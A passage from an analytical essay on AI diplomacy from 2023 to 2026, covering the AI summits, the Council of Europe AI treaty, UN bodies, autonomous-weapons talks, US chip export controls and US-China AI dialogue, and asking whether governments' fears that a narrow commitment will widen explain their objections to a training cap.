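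Britain's stated reason for declining holds up less well. The completed treaty of 1951 removed the uncertainty that ministers had complained about, and Britain still did not join. The evidence from Kyoto is mixed. Developing countries accepted a mechanism without national limits, which suggests that their objection to limits was sincere. But when New Zealand openly offered conditions and exemptions, they refused even to form a group to discuss them. Many of them probably worried that "voluntary" would turn into "binding", but also held a simpler view, that rich countries had caused the problem and should act first. Brazil's delegate said, "until you deliver, we don't discuss".

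A third check is whether the government applies its principle elsewhere. Hansard's *Schuman Plan* records a speaker in the Commons debate on the coal and steel plan recalling that the same British government had accepted an international atomic authority with powers to inspect, to license research and to own nuclear fuel. The Soviet Union had objected to surrendering sovereignty in that case. Britain therefore had no absolute objection to supranational bodies, as its officials had already admitted in their secret report. The American position on cloning was more consistent, since President Bush was asking Congress for the same total ban at home, though the Senate never passed it.

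Knowing what a state stood to lose also helps in judging its stated reasons. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait called for deleting the article on voluntary commitments, and both would have sold less oil if more countries had limited their emissions. Uganda had less to lose, because its emissions were very low and New Zealand's plan would have exempted it as one of the least developed countries. Its warning that voluntary commitments would not stay voluntary is therefore easier to take at face value, although Uganda may also have been supporting its bloc.

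Most of these governments probably had a real fear that was also useful to them. The best a negotiator can do is ask, before drafting an assurance, what exact change would be enough, and get the answer in writing. If the objector names a clause, as the United States did in 2001, the parties have something to trade. If it accepts the change and then raises a new objection, the others can stop weakening the text on its behalf.

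## The diplomatic record on AI, 2023 to 2026

Since November 2023, governments have issued a series of summit declarations on AI, adopted one treaty, created two UN bodies and reached a few spoken understandings. Almost none of this is binding, and the oldest item is three years old. This record helps show how governments reason about a first commitment, but it is too recent to show what such commitments lead to.

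### The summits: frontier safety loses its place

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The subject was "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the closing declaration. They singled out the risks of misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also mentioned bias, privacy and the needs of developing countries as secondary issues.

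The Seoul summit of May 2024 added innovation and inclusion to the agenda alongside safety. It also came closer to setting a limit on AI than any other summit has. Sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed a statement agreeing to work on shared thresholds for severe risks and to have proposals ready for the next summit. China did not sign it, and the next summit produced no thresholds.

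The agenda had widened by the Paris summit of February 2025, which France and India co-chaired. The summit's closing statement covered access to AI for poorer countries, jobs, market concentration and energy use as well as safety. About sixty countries signed it, including China but not the United States or Britain.

A British government spokesperson said that the text lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance" and did too little about the harder questions of national security. The spokesperson added that Britain agreed with much of the text, and Britain signed separate statements in Paris on cybersecurity and sustainability. The United States gave no comparable explanation. The closest it came was Vice President JD Vance's speech to the summit, in which he said "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety". He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just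 as it was taking off, and complained about foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies.

Neither Britain nor the United States said it feared that the statement's scope would expand. The broader agenda may still have mattered to Britain, because the new subjects took space from the one it cared about most. Some governments in the cloning talks also refused a text because of what it left out. The American refusal is harder to attribute to the agenda, since a new president with a different view of regulation had taken office three weeks earlier.

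The New Delhi summit of February 2026 makes breadth look even less important. Its agenda ranged from workers' skills to shared computing resources, and more than 80 countries endorsed the declaration, this time including the United States and Britain. The initiatives in it were voluntary. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and head of the American delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States was evidently willing to endorse a broad text that imposed no obligations on it.

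The host of each summit largely chooses its subjects, so the four hosts set different agendas without any formal amendment. This gives advocates of a narrow safety agreement more reason to worry than sceptics, because the work on risk thresholds lost its place on the agenda, while no country acquired a duty it had not accepted.

### The Council of Europe treaty: each party sets part of its own scope

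The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU signed on the first day.

The hardest question was whether the treaty should cover private companies. American negotiators, who took part although the United States is not a member of the Council of Europe, wanted it to cover only public authorities, while the EU wanted it to cover companies too. Under the compromise in Article 3, every party must apply the treaty to its public authorities and to companies acting for them. Each party must also "address" the risks from other companies' AI activities in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, and declare whether it will do so by applying the treaty's obligations or by taking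 other measures. A party may change this declaration at any time.

The treaty excludes national defence altogether, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A training run by itself would therefore usually fall outside the treaty.

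This arrangement resembles Gilligan's solution of separate limits for separate members. It got governments with incompatible views to sign one text, and each party decides by its own declaration whether to cover companies more fully. Amendments need every party's acceptance. But the duty to address risks from private actors is already binding, so campaigners at home may cite it against a government that signed intending to regulate only its own ministries.

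The exemptions suited a treaty about rights, but they would defeat a limit on training, because the runs that worry Scher and colleagues take place before release, in private companies or military programmes. The drafters of a compute cap therefore can't offer the concessions that made this treaty easy to sign. Signing also committed the United States to little, because it has not ratified the treaty.

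### The UN panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The resolution limits both to non-military uses of AI. The panel writes reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can describe a danger but not tell governments how to respond.

The United States nevertheless came to oppose them within weeks. That September, Kratsios told the Security Council that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American delegate called the panel a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence.

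The panel cannot prescribe anything, so the charge of overreach makes more sense as a worry about what the panel might become. That worry fits Haas's theory, in which permanent institutions with their own staff drive much of any further integration. However, the American government did not describe any such mechanism. It has also opposed UN activities that have nothing to do with AI, so general hostility to the organisation would explain its vote just as well.

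Many governments want a broad agenda because other countries control the narrow one. In 2024, a UN advisory body looked at seven AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven rich countries belonged to all of them and 118 countries belonged to none. Governments left out of such initiatives ask for training, computing power and a share of the benefits. China sponsored a General Assembly resolution on these requests in July 2024, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote. President Xi Jinping made the same case at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, calling for shared governance rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

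These governments have a fair point about representation. But their support for broad talks is weak evidence of how they would vote on a narrow ban. They might accept one in return for access to chips, or see it as an attempt to preserve the current order.

### Autonomous weapons and the civilian economy

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any state can block a decision. Opponents of a ban have argued that it would spread to things nobody meant to forbid. Russia wrote in 2017 that civilian and military autonomous systems rest on the same technologies, and that the talks should not restrict people's freedom to benefit from those technologies. The United States defended the military uses in 2018, arguing that autonomy could make strikes more accurate and spare civilians, so governments should encourage such technology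 instead of stigmatising it.

In 2019 the negotiating group largely accepted the argument about civilian technology. One of its eleven guiding principles is that its measures should not hamper progress in, or access to, peaceful uses of intelligent autonomous technologies. Russia and the United States continued to oppose a binding ban. Granting an objection tests whether it is the main one, as in the small-arms talks of 2001. By that test, the fear for civilian technology was not the main objection to a ban.

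Supporters of a treaty reply that they want to regulate what a weapon does, whatever software is in it. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of chlorine as a weapon, but companies can still make it for peaceful purposes. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people or have unpredictable effects. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on targets, duration and area of use, and a requirement for human supervision. These rules would not stop a company from selling image-recognition software to a hospital.

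The reply is weaker for other military AI. A program that recommends targets to an officer can use the same sensors and models as one that fires by itself. An officer with two seconds to approve each strike has very little control, so a rule that required real human control would soon have to address how the program makes its recommendations. The American concern that an agreement would widen to neighbouring military uses is therefore plausible, even if Washington had other reasons for its position.

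A state can also support a ban but define the banned weapons so narrowly that the ban restricts little. In 2018, China supported a ban on using autonomous weapons, but defined them as systems that nobody can stop once started and that learn beyond what humans expect, which few armies would want. In December 2024, the General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold further consultations in New York, outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Supporters of the landmine and cluster munition bans had also gone outside that convention.

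### Geneva, 2024: proposed limits as a trap

Talks between the United States and China matter more for a training limit than all of these, since most drafts would depend on those two governments. Presidents Xi and Biden authorised the talks at Woodside, California, in November 2023. A large American delegation went to Geneva in 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls on chips.

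Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials "naturally view" any American proposal to restrict a capability "as being a trap". This is an American's account of what Chinese officials thought, and a proposal can be a trap even if its scope never widens. A limit can hurt the weaker party as soon as it takes effect, by holding it below a leader that has already trained its largest models.

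Sullivan also offered a more innocent explanation, which was that Chinese officials found talk of extreme risks abstract because their policy focused on spreading AI through factories and services. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts this. He says leading Chinese developers follow American work closely and talk openly about their shortage of computing power. The Los Angeles Times itself suggests that new talks could follow a familiar pattern in which Beijing says it is behind and wins concessions.

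An agreement could also fail over verification, even if both sides were happy to keep it narrow. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment described how hard some Americans find it to believe that China isn't pursuing human-level AI, and asked whether China's stated focus might hide a programme "in the mountains somewhere".

### Chip export controls: a limit that kept moving

Chinese officials in Geneva had recently seen the United States expand its export controls on chips, which limit access to computing power. The controls are not an agreement, so their expansion is not scope creep in the sense used here. But it shows how a compute limit can grow when the government that wrote it can revise it alone.

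The Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the US Commerce Department, issued the first controls on 7 October 2022. Its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) summarizes them as covering advanced chips, computers that contain such chips, and items for making chips and supercomputers. The bureau revised the controls a year later and has revised them repeatedly since.

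| Date | Change | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment sent to China | First controls |
| January 2023 | The same controls for Macau | Wider |
| October 2023 | More chips, end uses and countries | Wider |
| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory, and more goods made outside the United States | Wider |
| January 2025 | Customer checks by chipmakers, and a worldwide system of country tiers | Wider |
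| May 2025 | The new administration says it will not enforce the tiers | Narrower |
| By late 2026 | Licences for some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China | Narrower |
| November 2026 | Remote access and five more countries covered, tiers formally repealed | Both |

Most of the widening followed evasion, or the fear of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it extended the controls to Macau because goods might pass through it to the mainland. The 2022 rule had covered a chip only if it was both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers versions with slower connections, and in 2023 the Bureau dropped the connection test. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* (2023), a trade law firm's summary, describes the 2023 changes as closing loopholes and cites press reports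 that officials expected to update the rules at least once a year. The December 2024 rules added memory. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security BIS issues concurrent rules* explains that they aimed both to delay China's advanced AI and to impair its domestic chip industry, a broader aim than keeping particular goods from particular armies.

The rule of November 2026 restricts remote access to computing power. Until then, a Chinese company could lawfully rent it from a data centre in, say, Malaysia. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), anyone who knows that covered chips are going to a data centre serving Chinese-headquartered companies, above a set amount of computing power, now needs a licence wherever that centre is. Chips already installed can come under the rule if the operator later takes on such customers,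 and centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

The American rule's threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At half their rated speed, that many chips would perform 10^24 FLOP in about a month, so the threshold is close to that of MIRI's proposed ban. The rule's drafters called it "a logical extension of existing controls". Barnett makes a similar argument about a training cap, that the first restriction will not work unless a second one stops people from evading it.

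The controls have loosened as well as grown. In its last days, Biden's administration issued the country tiers along with a restriction on exporting the parameters of advanced trained models, which extended the controls from hardware to the models themselves. The 2026 rule repeals both. Since nobody had ever enforced the tiers, the repeal changed less than it seems to. The H200 licences, which VOA reports, relaxed the controls in practice.

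Domestic politics created pressure both for and against tighter restrictions. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the House of Representatives had already passed a bill to cover remote access, while senators wanted Congress to review chip licences. The rule came days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned over his ties to an executive whose company was suspected of diverting chips. But President Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on that company to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. The United States changed course several times in four years, even though it had no treaty partner to satisfy.

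### How Beijing reads the controls

Chinese officials describe the controls as something close to scope creep. The day after the November rule came out, the foreign ministry complained that the United States had repeatedly "overstretched" the concept of national security, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said that Washington had "generalized the concept of national security", Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported. Both ministries added that the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed.

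A Chinese negotiator has some reason to expect that an American definition of danger will expand. If the United States now proposed a cap at 10^24 FLOP, Beijing could point out that American export controls on chips were extended to memory and then to rented computing. The controls are an imperfect precedent for a treaty, because China has no vote on American export rules but would have one on any treaty it joined. China's complaint also has an obvious commercial motive. China objected to the controls in 2022, before they had expanded, and their stated purpose from the start was to hold back Chinese military uses.

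Other countries have more reason to complain of widening, because the November rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Singapore is covered even though it was one of nine countries that joined the United States, at about the same time, in a declaration on protecting AI supply chains (etnet, *【ＡＩ】美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架，中方：不應在AI領域搞「小圈子」*, 2026). Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026) reports that China's spokeswoman responded to the declaration by saying that nobody should form closed, exclusive circles in AI. She was objecting to China being left out, rather than to it being drawn in.

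### From nuclear command to an incident channel

The first agreement between the United States and China on AI was extremely narrow. In Peru in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes this as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, but the White House's wording at the time covered only the decision itself. Early-warning systems and target planning could still use AI. The agreement included no inspections, and neither country was known to want AI in charge of its missiles, so both gave up almost nothing by agreeing.

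Sullivan called the 2024 understanding "a breaking of the seal" and told the incoming Trump team to continue the talks. The team showed little interest at first. Sullivan and the newspaper both say this changed in the spring of 2026, and the newspaper attributes the change to alarm in both capitals over Mythos, an Anthropic model able to break into computer systems. If the newspaper is right, a shared danger revived the talks, and the 2024 understanding mainly showed that talks were possible.

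In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The first exchange took place during that month's trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The two sides did not agree on a name for the subject. The White House calls it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and says that both leaders adopted the term, while China's foreign ministry kept to "AI" in its own statement (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). A bigger gap is that the White House did not define an incident, as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

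A channel for warnings doesn't limit anyone's AI, but it may require substantial new rules and staffing. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents at home. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably assign technical staff. If they did all this, each would have a reporting law, a definition of a dangerous event and officials who knew their counterparts. In Volokh's account, this kind of information and experience makes a later step easier. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution made the same point more hopefully, saying that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for more.

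The American government objected in advance to scope creep in its AI dialogue with China. Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and rejected "a globalist scheme of control", according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. No other official statement in this record is so plainly about scope creep. He accepted the dialogue as a first step but opposed expanding it into global governance.

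Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for Washington, has meanwhile added subjects to them. In a speech on 10 November, he said that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that the need for "new areas of risk management" would grow as AI advances (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Sharing test methods binds neither side, but it widens the agenda beyond the emergency line that the leaders had agreed to seven weeks earlier. The governments set the next round for 27 November, again within the framework for trade talks (United Daily News, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, 2026).

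### Human control: any decision, or only major ones?

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human control of military AI. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) records that he described the agreement in more than one way. He said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Later in the interview, he spoke only of not launching a major military operation without a human.

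Under the first wording, the two leaders promised to give up most autonomous weapons, but under the last they promised something close to what both armed forces presumably do already. A drone that picks out and hits one vehicle, for example, makes a military decision, but few officers would call that a major operation.

VOA reported that neither government included the understanding in a written statement, so there is no text to show whether the narrow reading is correct. According to the Chinese foreign ministry, Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, but the ministry's account does not describe a specific mechanism they agreed on. The Pentagon had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command seven weeks earlier, which suggests that Washington prefers the narrow reading.

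The steps of 2024 and 2026 are weak evidence of spillover from nuclear weapons to military decisions in general, because one of them is a promise that exists only in one minister's recollection. Such a promise also offers less protection against widening than a treaty would, since either side can restate it more broadly and accuse the other of breaking it. Either side can also restate it more narrowly or forget it.

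Bessent told CNBC that the United States "must stay ahead" and that the understanding on human control had nothing to do with competition. The two issues seem to have stayed separate even under strain. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reported that China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures over the chip rule two days before the summit. The leaders met anyway, and Xi still asked for cooperation on safety. Talks this loose can survive a dispute about chips, but a training cap might not, because chips would be its subject.

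### Fear of widening and other motives

Relatively few of the objections in this record are about a commitment growing.

| Objection | What the speaker said was wrong | Main motive it points to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Britain, Paris statement, 2025 | Too vague on governance, too little on security | Content |
| Vance, Paris speech, 2025 | Regulation would harm the industry | Competition and cost |
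| United States, UN panel, 2026 | The UN exceeds its mandate | Distrust of the institution, perhaps widening |
| Russia, autonomous weapons, 2017 | Limits would reach civilian technology | Widening, with military reasons behind it |
| China, Geneva, 2024 | The risks are theoretical and chip controls are the real issue | Competition |
| China, chip rule, 2026 | National security has become too broad an idea | Widening of a rule it never accepted |
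| Kratsios, dialogue with China, 2026 | Talks could drift toward global governance | Widening |

Nearly all of them involve competition. Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", and a government that believes this has reason to reject a cap even if it doesn't fear that the cap will lead to broader limits. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said in May 2026 that American policymakers gave almost no support to formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw a winner-take-all race. After the September summit, Kyle Chan of Brookings called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

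Although Trump has rejected "globalist regulation", he said after Shenzhen that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as these did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. He and Kratsios seem to object most to universal bodies, and less to a deal between two governments. If so, they would worry more about an agreement adding members than about it adding subjects. An American negotiator with that worry could accept the two-member Council in MIRI's draft more easily than a conference where every state has a vote, though the draft's ban would still face the objection about cost.

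The United States has, in a sense, passed the test of accepting an arrangement once the feature it fears is removed. It voted against a UN panel that could only write reports, but within the same year it joined a channel with China that has no international staff or outside members, even though that channel might require new duties for American companies. Nobody has tested China in a similar way. Doing so would require an American proposal to limit training on both sides and freeze chip controls at their current level, and no American government has offered one.
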